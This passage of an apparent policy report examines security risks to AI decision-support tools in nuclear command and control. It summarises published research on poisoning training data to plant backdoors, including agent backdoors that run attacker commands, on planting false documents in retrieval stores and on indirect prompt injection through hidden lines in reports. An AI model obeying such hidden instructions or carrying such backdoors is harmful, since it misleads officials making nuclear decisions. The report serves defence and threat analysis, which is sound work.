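# Cybersecurity requirements for AI decision-support models in nuclear command, control and communications

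## What nuclear decision-support models do and what they store

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a country's leaders receive warning of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their nuclear forces. Some NC3 software consists of decision-support models, which analyse information or simulate outcomes for the people making these decisions but issue no orders. A model may merge sensor readings into a single picture, estimate where a missile will land, or simulate how a crisis could develop under different choices. Governments are now studying AI for this work.

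A nuclear decision-support model stores intelligence and strategic assumptions that a rival government would like to read, and its results may go to officials who have only minutes to act on them. An intruder who changes what those officials see, or makes the model fail in a crisis, could do more harm than one who only reads its data, so the model needs protection from tampering and disruption as well as spying.

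### What NC3 consists of

Most of the public detail concerns the United States. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to its NC3 system. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information on friendly and hostile forces. Planning means developing and revising options for using nuclear weapons and other forces. Decision-making covers review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction means carrying out the resulting orders, including orders to stop, and preventing unauthorised use. Force management means keeping crews trained, equipment maintained and both deployed. Decision-support models mainly serve the first three functions.

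US officials hold the whole system to an "always/never" rule. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever be launched or explode by accident or without presidential authority. A valid launch order would satisfy this rule even if the president gave it because a screen showed an attack that was not happening. Much of decision-support security aims to prevent such orders.

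In *Q&A* (July 2025), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Sylvia Mishra counts about 204 US nuclear command, control and communications systems. Cortino and Murphy, writing for the same think tank ten months later, give a figure of more than 250 individual components. Neither source provides a full list, and any total depends on how the systems are divided. The components include early-warning satellites and radars, fixed and airborne command posts, undersea cables, radio links, and receivers aboard the vehicles that carry the weapons. Some of the links run over commercial infrastructure. The armed services added the components one at a time from the 1950s on, and the last significant upgrade of equipment and facilities was in the 1980s.

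Most of these systems also serve conventional military operations. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, call this the entanglement problem and worry that an adversary could mistake a conventional action for a nuclear one. Entanglement also complicates cybersecurity, because "the nuclear system" has no clear boundary within which to apply stricter protection. Among other countries, Russia runs a network of comparable age and size, China has a simpler one with less old hardware to work around, and India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres. Much of the detail is secret in every country, and Saltini and colleagues say they inferred parts of their account from open literature.

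### Between warning and decision

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground-based radars then track the missile along its path. US practice is to raise an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Under this rule, known as dual phenomenology, the two confirmations should come from sensors that work on different physical principles, so that a single fault or deception cannot produce both.

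The US Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system then combines the raw feeds and characterises the threat. Other programs calculate each incoming weapon's trajectory, time to impact and likely point of impact, and compare the tracks with intelligence databases to judge whether the alarm is genuine. Human analysts check the output, but Saltini and colleagues note that time is so short that pre-configured software does much of the calculation and flags what is most urgent.

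Officials then meet in a series of conferences, which Hays (2026) describes in *On the Precipice*. The first conferences assess the warning data, the next coordinate a response as the signs of an attack become clearer, and the last oversee the transmission of orders. The president chooses from a library of pre-planned options or from ones that planners have adapted to the crisis. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles.

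Decision support covers the period after the sensors have reported and before the president chooses. Saltini and colleagues name four kinds of automation in modern NC3, three of which fall in that period: threat assessment, automatic reporting of the readiness of nuclear forces, and command-centre software that presents options with their consequences. The fourth composes authenticated launch messages once a human has decided. Because it prepares orders, it is not a decision-support model as the term is used here.

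Planners also use contingency modules and interactive simulations to explore hypothetical scenarios long before any alarm. These tools can store far more information than a warning display needs. They can also cause harm earlier, by shaping what officials expect to see when an alarm comes.

### How far AI has got by late 2026

Automation in this field dates back to at least the late 1950s, when the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, linked early-warning stations to the centres that controlled interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as still semi-automated and treats AI as something that could improve how they process, verify and present information. Mishra goes further, describing AI as already in use in sensors that detect and track threats and in software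 that looks for anomalies in intelligence feeds, but she names no particular system. These accounts suggest that machine learning is used in equipment that feeds NC3, but none of them identifies a fielded AI model that recommends courses of action to a president.

The second kind of tool is among the projects. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, has said for two years that it wants AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* reports that STRATCOM's then commander, Gen. Anthony Cotton, argued in October 2024 that AI and data analytics would give "decision advantage". His written statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays reproduces, describes opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports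 that Cotton's successor, Adm. Richard Correll, has said AI can provide decision-support tools and wargaming systems that model missions quickly. In another speech, which Salem reports in *STRATCOM*, Correll listed AI integration and NC3 modernisation as concurrent Pentagon efforts, which does not establish that the AI integration is part of the NC3 modernisation.

STRATCOM is setting up an NC3 Innovation Alliance to bring in technology from companies and universities, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*, but the notice covers NC3 technology in general, not decision-support models specifically. OpenAI and Anthropic have arrangements with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them, under which government experts test the companies' models on nuclear subjects, but this is research and evaluation outside the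 command system.

Observers disagree about how much AI is being used in NC3 beyond what the public record shows. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI is already under way, which they infer from official statements and partnerships. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on contracts and commanders' remarks to claim, without official confirmation, that AI is entering the systems that predict launches. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp see less activity. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, they write that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, though some effort continues, including AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "AI in NC3". The term covers both pattern recognition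 in a radar and a model that compares strike options, and the evidence for the first is much better.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to this. In the United States, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and STRATCOM has promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. A human who decides in good faith from a falsified display would still meet most of these commitments, so the display still needs to be secured.

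### The Digital Twin Nuclear Decision Framework

The most explicit public proposal for a simulation tool of this kind comes from outside government. *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposes that nuclear-armed states build digital twins of their own nuclear decision-making, using a design called the Digital Twin Nuclear Decision Framework. A digital twin is a virtual model of a real system or process that its operators keep up to date with data from the original. Engineers and manufacturers used the technique first. The European Leadership Network, a London-based body of past, present and future European leaders, wrote the policy brief with the AI and Cyber Futures Institute, a research centre, and published it in April 2025. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the work.

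Pogrebna and colleagues want officials to explore nuclear crises in simulation because there is little historical evidence to learn from. Aviation analysts can study large sets of past incidents, but nuclear crises are rare and scholars dispute which events to count. Statistical risk models also capture groupthink and fixed images of the enemy poorly. In a simulation, officials could replay the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 or the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 with one variable changed, and ask whether events would have gone differently.

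The same shortage limits the twin, because a model of nuclear escalation has almost no real outcomes to check its results against. It also creates a security risk that the brief does not discuss. If somebody shifted the model's estimates by a modest amount, its users might never find out from the results alone, whereas people notice tampering with a weather model when the forecasts go wrong.

The framework has five components:

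1. Data Ingestion & Crisis Modelling continuously brings in geopolitical intelligence and combines it with AI-driven analysis of escalation and replicas of past crises.
2. NC3 System Resilience Testing simulates failures in the command system itself, including cyber intrusions, misinformation and attacks with quantum computers. The network's earlier checklist for governments, the Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework, can plug in here.
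3. Decision Pathway Analysis examines the human side: cognitive biases, outside pressures, and the ways in which an adversary may misread events.
4. Scenario-Based Learning & Policy Adaptation lets policymakers test strategies, refine AI-assisted decision trees and adjust policy as the real situation changes.
5. Oversight & Safeguards is there to keep the models transparent and accountable, and to stop states from using them for offensive strategy or automated escalation.

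Pogrebna and colleagues distinguish a twin from an ordinary simulation by its two-way flow of information. Traditional simulation tools usually run without real-time data, whereas the twin receives data as events unfold, and policymakers work with it as it changes. The brief does not map the return path in detail, but one can roughly reconstruct it from the components: intelligence flows in, assessments and scenarios flow out to officials, and their choices and revised policies go back into the model. Each of these transfers crosses the tool's boundary and needs protection, and there are far more of them than in a tabletop exercise with a fixed script.

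An early prototype exists. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the two organisations ran structured exercises with an international group of experts on nuclear decision-making and emerging technologies. The prototype reproduced some aspects of high-level decision-making, and the exercises were meant to show how such models could identify escalation triggers, assess AI-driven warning systems and counter misinformation spread by cyber means. Pogrebna and colleagues describe it as a baseline at a low technology readiness level, meaning it is far from operational use. It covered offensive cyber capabilities, AI and deepfakes, three of the six technologies in the wider project. The tests left out drones and other autonomous systems, counter-space weapons and quantum technologies, even though the brief recommends using twins to plan the move to new encryption.

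The brief reports that crisis escalation modelling was among the most valuable uses, and that large-scale twins "could" give decision-makers useful data. It gives no number of participants, measure of performance or comparison with a conventional wargame. The exercises show that experts found the idea worth pursuing, but not that a twin improves decisions. The brief also describes no test of whether the prototype itself could withstand an attack.

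Pogrebna and colleagues write that twins store sensitive intelligence and strategic insights, so "their cybersecurity needs to be as robust as NC3 systems themselves". They add that "quantum-secured encryption and redundant verification layers" will be necessary to prevent adversarial tampering, and that these issues "may be alleviated by using twins offline (on device)". In that passage they do not specify algorithms, hardware or tests, or explain what "redundant" means. Elsewhere in the brief, they suggest that a civil-society working group study how to make twins secure and tamper-proof, so they seem to regard the question as open.

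The benchmark is hard to use in practice. Hays describes a rigorous certification process for NC3 systems, but its rules are classified, and he considers it unsettled how AI tools in data fusion or decision support could meet the same standard. "Quantum-secured" is imprecise. It most likely refers to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist quantum ones, since the brief elsewhere discusses moving to post-quantum cryptographic standards. The suggestion to keep the twin offline is hard to reconcile with its definition as continuously updated, so choosing how to deploy it involves a trade-off.

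Pogrebna and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to exchange risk-reduction data, and they propose technical exchanges on twin data with states that have no nuclear weapons. They also warn that a rival may suspect that a twin supports plans for a pre-emptive attack. Some openness would help ease that suspicion, but a government can share selected outputs only if it has kept them separate from everything else in the tool.

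### What such a tool stores

The brief contains no inventory, and any real one would be secret. The list below is an inference from the five components and from how AI models generally work.

| Stored item | What it contains | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that determine how the AI model behaves | How the tool responds to any situation, by running a copy |
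| Training data | Past crises, exercise records, expert judgements, older intelligence | Which precedents and sources the state relies on |
| Current intelligence | Recent reporting on forces, politics and alerts | What the state knows now, and perhaps how it found out |
| Scenarios | The crises that officials chose to simulate, with their branches and results | What the state fears, and where it thinks it is weak |
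| Profiles of adversary leaders | Assumptions about how particular leaders perceive events and respond | What behaviour the state expects, and so what would surprise it |
| Settings | Alarm thresholds, the weight given to each source, system instructions | How much activity would pass without an alarm |
| Logs | The questions that leaders and staff asked, the options they compared, the answers | What the leadership is worried about and considering |

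Some of these are more sensitive than their names suggest. Resilience testing requires a detailed virtual copy of the command network and produces a record of the faults it finds. A government would normally restrict such a record as tightly as its most sensitive secrets. Decision Pathway Analysis looks at the state's own officials as well as its adversaries, so the profiles may include the habits and biases of the people who use the tool. Logs can also be sensitive, because in a crisis a list of the options that a president's staff compared in the past hour might be more useful to the other side than the model.

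The items also stay useful for different lengths of time. A report on today's submarine movements may lose most of its value in weeks, while a leader's profile or a map of a command network can stay useful for years. Most of this material already exists in separate government offices with separate access rules. The twin gathers and links it in one place, which is why the demand for NC3-grade protection should be taken seriously even though the prototype was modest. Both the stored items and the inputs that arrive during use are open to tampering, meaning any unauthorised change to a model, its data, its inputs or its outputs.

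### Basic security terms

Security engineers consider three properties of what they protect. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without authority, whether maliciously or by accident. Availability means that authorised users can use the information and the tool when they need them. The most important property depends on the item. Confidentiality is the main concern for logs. Integrity comes first for settings, because a wrong alarm threshold does damage even if no outsider ever reads it. Availability matters most for anything officials would consult during the 15 to 30 minutes of a missile warning, and much less for a planning exercise that staff could rerun the next day.

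Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It keeps data confidential while it is stored or sent, but a program normally has to decrypt the data before using it. Many modern encryption methods add a check that reveals changes made in transit. That check cannot detect changes an intruder makes before encryption or after decryption, so encryption alone cannot provide the protection from tampering that Pogrebna and colleagues want it to provide.

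A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes is therefore a quick way to check whether model weights have changed since someone recorded their hash. However, a person who can replace the file can often also replace a hash stored beside it.

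A digital signature deals with that weakness. The signer combines the file's hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. This check covers only the file's origin and whether it has been altered. If an intelligence office signs a report that contains planted information, the signature will still be valid and the twin will take in the report.

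## How a stored model or its intelligence can be altered or read

An attacker can alter a decision-support model, or the material it works from, at any stage between training and the final display. A validly signed report that contains planted information is one example. The designs and defences of real nuclear systems are secret, so the public evidence comes from experiments on commercial and openly published AI models. Most of these are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment.

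This evidence applies to some parts of NC3 better than others. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the AI now in nuclear systems as narrow, meaning that each tool does one bounded task. Missile-warning software, for example, uses fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory. It has no training data to poison, but an intruder could still change its rules or thresholds. Machine-learning tools are vulnerable to attacks on their training, and language models are also vulnerable to instructions hidden in the text they read. A digital twin like the one Pogrebna and colleagues propose, which would apply AI to a continuous flow of geopolitical intelligence, could be vulnerable to all of these attacks.

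The table follows a model from training to output. Its last column is a judgement about what would reach a user's screen.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Access needed | What an official would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The examples from which the model learns | A way to publish or supply text that the developers collect | Normal behaviour until a trigger appears |
| Document store | The reports that the model searches before it answers | A way to get a document filed | A wrong answer with sources attached |
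| Incoming reports | Instructions concealed in a text | A way to get that text in front of the model | A summary with something missing |
| Running model | Weights or program code in memory | A program running on the same processor | Nonsense, a crash, or a fluent wrong answer |
| Output | The text or figures after the model has finished | Control of the display software or its data link | An ordinary screen |

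### Poisoned training data

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, much of it from the public web, then fine-tune it on smaller, selected sets of examples. Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data for either stage, often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text.

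*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. These had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. They then gave the trained models ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the models' output was.

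A backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents in the training text, but with 250 the trigger reliably produced gibberish at every model size tested, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This result may matter more to a defence ministry than the one on pretraining, because a ministry is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on its own records than to build one from scratch. Fine-tuning examples often come from outside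 contractors. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker might insert poisoned examples through them, but add that the feasibility of this is less well studied.

The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, but an official who received gibberish would stop using the tool. For a rival government, a more useful backdoor would make the model slightly underrate one country's military preparations, in plausible prose, whenever a certain subject came up. The researchers did not show that 250 documents could teach a model to do this, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

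### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then put each model through a complete course of clean training, which made it an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

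It survived, and the most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that contained a company's name. With this trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, and the two smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. With a trigger made of rare symbols, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor, and only a test designed to look for backdoors would have had much chance of finding it. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. On a set of general tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. The backdoor hardly showed in the raw models. It emerged only after the first stage of further training on clean data, when the models learned the format in which users would address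 them. A buyer who examined the raw model and then fine-tuned it could therefore have checked too early.

Hu and colleagues poisoned one thousandth of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, which is roughly 240 times the text in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used in 2025. The backdoor in the largest model still worked some of the time when Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier study. They also counted a success if any of 32 attempts worked, which gives a higher figure than a single attempt would. Success rose with size across the three models, but all of them are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue.

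The file-path result is the most relevant one for a classified system. An attacker whose trigger is made of rare symbols has to get them into the model's input after deployment, which is difficult on a protected network. If the trigger were an ordinary string, such as the name of a missile type or a naval exercise area, the government's own reporting would supply it. On a device with no network connection, the command in this experiment could not have reached a server, but a backdoor that only subtly skews an assessment needs no connection. Nobody has shown publicly that poisoned pretraining can produce such a backdoor.

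### False documents in the store that the model searches

Many AI tools add to what the model learned in training by searching a store of documents for passages related to the user's question. They give the model the closest matches along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets staff update a tool by adding documents instead of retraining the model, so a twin that takes in new intelligence every day would probably use it. An attacker can then plant documents in the store without having to alter the model.

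In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a false answer to each of their target questions and planted five texts per question in a store of about 2.7 million. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the system gave the false answer 97% of the time. The attackers did not need to see the store's contents or query the model. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used fewer planted texts per question, steering the answers to about 2,000 varied questions with 100 texts and over 90% success.

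These success rates depend on how the store works. Practical systems usually cut documents into short passages, and a second program re-ranks the matches before the model receives them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that adding both steps cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG method from 84–93% to 12–17%, across six language models and three sets of questions. They then designed planted texts with these steps in mind, and the success rate rose to 89–96%. Four published defences lowered it only to 65–86%. These steps therefore protect well against an attacker who has not planned for them, but a foreign intelligence service probably would plan for them.

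Most of the test questions, such as who runs a company, had short factual answers, but questions about a government's intentions seldom do. The attacker also has to guess what officials will ask, and an experienced analyst may notice that five reports agree suspiciously well. The failure would still be hard to spot on the screen, because the tool would present its wrong answer with the documents that support it.

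On a government network, the attacker's main difficulty is getting a false document filed. Intelligence services have long fed one another false reports through double agents and staged radio traffic. A searchable store gives such reports a new advantage because basic search ranks texts by how closely they match the question, while a good analyst also considers how reliable the source has been. A planted report that a human reader would have set aside could therefore be among the first passages the model receives.

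### Instructions hidden in intelligence reports

A planted document can also contain commands. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they read as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the software to approve it for interview. The software may obey the line instead of treating it as part of the document. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. In intelligence work, a foreign news article or an intercepted email might contain a hidden line telling the model to leave certain ship movements out of its summary. Intelligence agencies routinely collect texts written by their adversaries, so they cannot avoid this risk by reading only trusted material.

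*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios that involved using software tools, writing code and operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed at least occasionally, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some attack strategies worked across several families of models. The organisers have since repeated the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, which suggests that developers do not regard the problem as solved.

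If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 139 attempts would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. Contestants could see whether an attempt had worked and adjust the next one, but a foreign service that plants text for a classified system may never learn the result. The contest also counted harmful actions, and a model that only writes assessments can take few of those. It can still omit information, and a reader cannot easily notice a missing sentence in a summary of 500 reports.

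The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) calls prompt injection a residual risk that no product can fully remove. It advises designers to assume that a language model is "inherently confusable" and to limit the damage it can do when confused. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's advice that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. A tool that briefs officials during a missile warning is probably such a system. A tool that helps staff design exercises might tolerate the risk if somebody checks its summaries against the originals.

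### Weights corrupted in memory

A model can also go wrong while the stored file is intact. To run the model, a computer copies its weights into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculation. Memory chips hold each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electrical charge. Rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip some of the bits. Engineers call this Rowhammer, and for about a decade they knew it mainly as a weakness of ordinary computer memory.

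In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 of the kind found in workstations. A single flipped bit in the right place cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The researchers assumed that the card's error correction was off. Error correction stores extra bits so the card can repair a single flip and detect a double one.

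In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to gain control of the card's memory, again with error correction off, which let them read and change other programs' data. By altering one branching instruction in an Nvidia mathematics library, they cut model accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing any weights. They also took control of the whole computer from an ordinary user's program.

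Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUThor* that it is not enough on the workstation card they tested. With error correction off, their improved method produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four card models, compared with 16 in the first study. At that rate, several bits sometimes flip together, which is more than error correction can repair. With error correction on, an A6000 crashed about once an hour on average, and the researchers still gained privileged access. They informed Nvidia in April 2026 and withheld the result until late August at the company's request.

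These attacks require the attacker to be running a program on the same card already. That is easy on a cloud machine shared between customers, but on a nuclear command computer it would take an insider, a compromised supplier or malware that had already got in. The demonstrations used workstation cards. *GPUBreach* notes that nobody had yet demonstrated the attack on the different type of memory used in large server processors, so a model on an isolated workstation may run on hardware closer to what was tested than a model in a data centre does.

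Users would notice if a model's accuracy fell to zero, so the important question for decision support is whether flipped bits can cause errors that nobody notices. The evidence on this is more limited. *TFL* (2026) describes flips aimed at chosen outputs of a language model, and cites earlier work in which the corrupted model kept writing fluent but incorrect text. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) claims that one flipped bit can bias a model's answers in a particular direction. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a single flip varied with the method of choosing the bit, and that some flips made a model tend to repeat the same string whatever the question, which users would soon notice. Subtle corruption appears possible, but it requires more precision than breaking the model.

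Comparing hashes of the stored file would not reveal any of this, because only the copy in memory has changed.

### Suppliers and insiders

An attacker who controls a supplier does not need most of these techniques. A company that trains a model can directly change its weights before delivery, and so could a thief with the company's credentials. The customer would receive a file with a valid signature and a matching hash, because both would be computed from the altered version. STRATCOM's plan to bring in NC3 technology from companies and universities gives it more products to choose from, but also adds organisations that an adversary might compromise.

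Suppliers of smaller parts also matter, because a model depends on code that its developers did not write. The *GPUBreach* experiment ruined models by changing a library that many AI programs share. Open models carry a related risk. A government that adapts one can inspect it, but so can everyone else. Wang and colleagues point out that an adversary could find the bits that matter in the public version and later attack the same positions in a product built on it.

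Insiders already have access that outsiders lack. Zou and colleagues name them as one route for planting texts in a private document store. Without any knowledge of AI, an administrator could also lower the weight that a tool gives to one source, or raise an alarm threshold slightly, and describe the change as routine tuning. Someone who maintains the display software could alter the figures before they reach the screen without touching the model, so protecting the output stage is as important as protecting the model's weights.

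A loyal intelligence officer who mistakes a forgery for a real document and files it has planted it as effectively as a spy would. The experiments measure what false material does once it is in the training data or the store, not how often the checks on a classified network would have stopped it. Their success rates therefore do not estimate the chance that an attack on a nuclear system would work.

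### Reading without altering

Stealing information doesn't change a tool's results, so an official can't detect the theft from the screen. Lin and colleagues used *GPUBreach* to read a language model's weights from graphics memory. With stolen weights, a rival could run a private copy of the tool and try different troop movements or public statements until it found a combination that caused little concern. The copy would be incomplete without the current intelligence and settings, but it would still show how the model weighs evidence.

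Stolen weights also make a model easier to alter, because an attacker can search them in advance for vulnerable bits, as with a published model. Nie and colleagues' main method for designing planted texts likewise relied on open models of the same type as those in the target system. Keeping a model's components secret therefore protects its integrity as well as its contents, and a leak that seems harmless may be preparation for tampering.

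A model can leak its training data. Language models memorise some passages word for word, and a person who can only ask questions can sometimes get them to reproduce those passages. If a ministry fine-tunes a model on secret reports, a user with clearance for the tool but not for the reports might recover parts of them. The recovered text is patchy, and the reader cannot always tell a memorised sentence from an invented one. The sensible precaution is to classify the weights at least as highly as the most secret material used in training.

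Reading query logs takes no special technique, because they are ordinary text files that anyone with access to the machine or its backups can copy. Suppose that a leader's staff asked 40 times in one evening whether the country's missile submarines could survive a surprise attack. The log would reveal, while the decision was still open, a fear that no official would state in public. Reading the logs also removes one of the main obstacles to poisoning a document store, because the attacker learns which questions to plant answers for.

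*GPUBreach* also showed that an attacker could read secret keys from an Nvidia library for post-quantum cryptography while the library was using them. The encryption method itself was sound, but even a sound method protects a link only as long as the computers at each end keep their keys secret.

### False alarms, masked attacks and outages

In an outage, the screen goes blank or the program stops, and officials know they must fall back on the raw sensor reports and the people who interpret them. A small bias has no such visible sign, so officials continue to rely on the tool.

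A hypothetical example shows how much a biased tool could change officials' estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose they put that chance at 1 in 100 before the tool reports, and an untampered tool would judge the new evidence 20 times more likely if an attack were under way than if it were not. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by 20, the standard way to combine these figures, gives a probability of about 17%. If somebody has altered the tool to triple that factor of 20, the probability is 38%, and if they have cut the factor to a third, it is 6%. All three probabilities would look reasonable on a screen, but officials might call a conference at 17%, disperse bombers at 38% and wait at 6%.

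A false alarm is more likely to be checked than a masked attack. When the tool raises an alarm, analysts and the threat conferences check it against other sensors. When the tool masks an attack by lowering its estimate or leaving out an indicator, few of these checks start while the warning time runs down, because people investigate an alert far more often than the absence of one.

Dual phenomenology protects against both errors only while the two kinds of sensor remain separate. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command. It merges data from more than 300 sensors that used to sit in separate systems, so operators can assess threats faster. But an intruder in any such software could make an infrared satellite and a radar appear to agree, and officials would see two confirmations that came from one falsified program. To keep the protection,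 officials need at least one way to receive each sensor's report without it passing through the model.

Attackers also have more reason to cause an error that raises no alarm than to cause a false alarm. A state that convinced its rival that missiles were coming would risk retaliation, so deliberate false alarms make most sense for a third party that wants two others to fight. A state planning a surprise attack would gain from masking it, though not decisively if the victim has submarines at sea that can retaliate later. More limited aims are easier to imagine. For example, a rival could make a crisis simulation overstate the danger of escalation, persuading officials to back down in a dispute they would otherwise have pursued. This would raise no alarm, and no later event would prove the simulation wrong.

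Outages can still be dangerous. If warning tools fail during a confrontation, officials may interpret the failure as the start of an attack, particularly when the equipment also serves conventional forces. An outage is also worse than a small bias if it removes the only source of information in the last few minutes. A hidden bias is the greater danger for planning tools and for warning tools with a working fallback.

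### AI-assisted attackers

Recent experiments suggest that forging a large number of convincing documents no longer takes a large staff, as security planners could once assume. Hu and colleagues had a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write their poisoned documents across 20 subject areas, with 500 topics in each and up to 50 styles, allowing half a million combinations. Nie and colleagues used GPT-4o for the first drafts of their planted passages. An attacker in late 2026 could obtain newer models than either of these.

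Such variety makes poisoned documents harder, though not impossible, to filter out. Hu and colleagues' documents all contained the same malicious command, which a filter could look for, but those written as ordinary prose had no common format to detect. Even a small state, or a group without state backing, could now produce such material. Planners should therefore assume that an attacker can write fluently on any subject, in any common format and in large quantities.

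An attacker must also get the documents past security. The researchers avoided this step by placing their texts directly in training sets and document stores they controlled. A forged intelligence report must imitate a restricted format and appear to come from a source the agency already trusts. To get it into a classified store, the attacker would need a double agent, a compromised account or a supplier with access.

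## Which security rules apply and how compliance is tested

No public US law, directive or manual appears to set cybersecurity requirements specifically for AI decision-support models in NC3. Several broader sets of rules would apply instead, some because the model serves the nuclear mission, others because it uses AI or because a contractor supplied part of it. The main AI rules date from December 2025 or later, and several of them leave the detailed requirements to documents that the Pentagon and other agencies still had to write.

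Any AI decision-support model for nuclear command, control and communications would almost certainly be a national security system, the US legal category for computer systems used in intelligence, military command or weapons. These systems must meet stricter security rules than other government systems. The Pentagon has long approved its systems through the Risk Management Framework. Staff choose security controls, such as access limits and audit records, and test whether they work. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would standardise and modernise this process across the armed services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

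The process suits conventional software better than trained models. An inspector can confirm that the system records everyone who opens the weights file, but it is much harder to confirm that the model has not learned something false.

### What a 2025 workshop found missing

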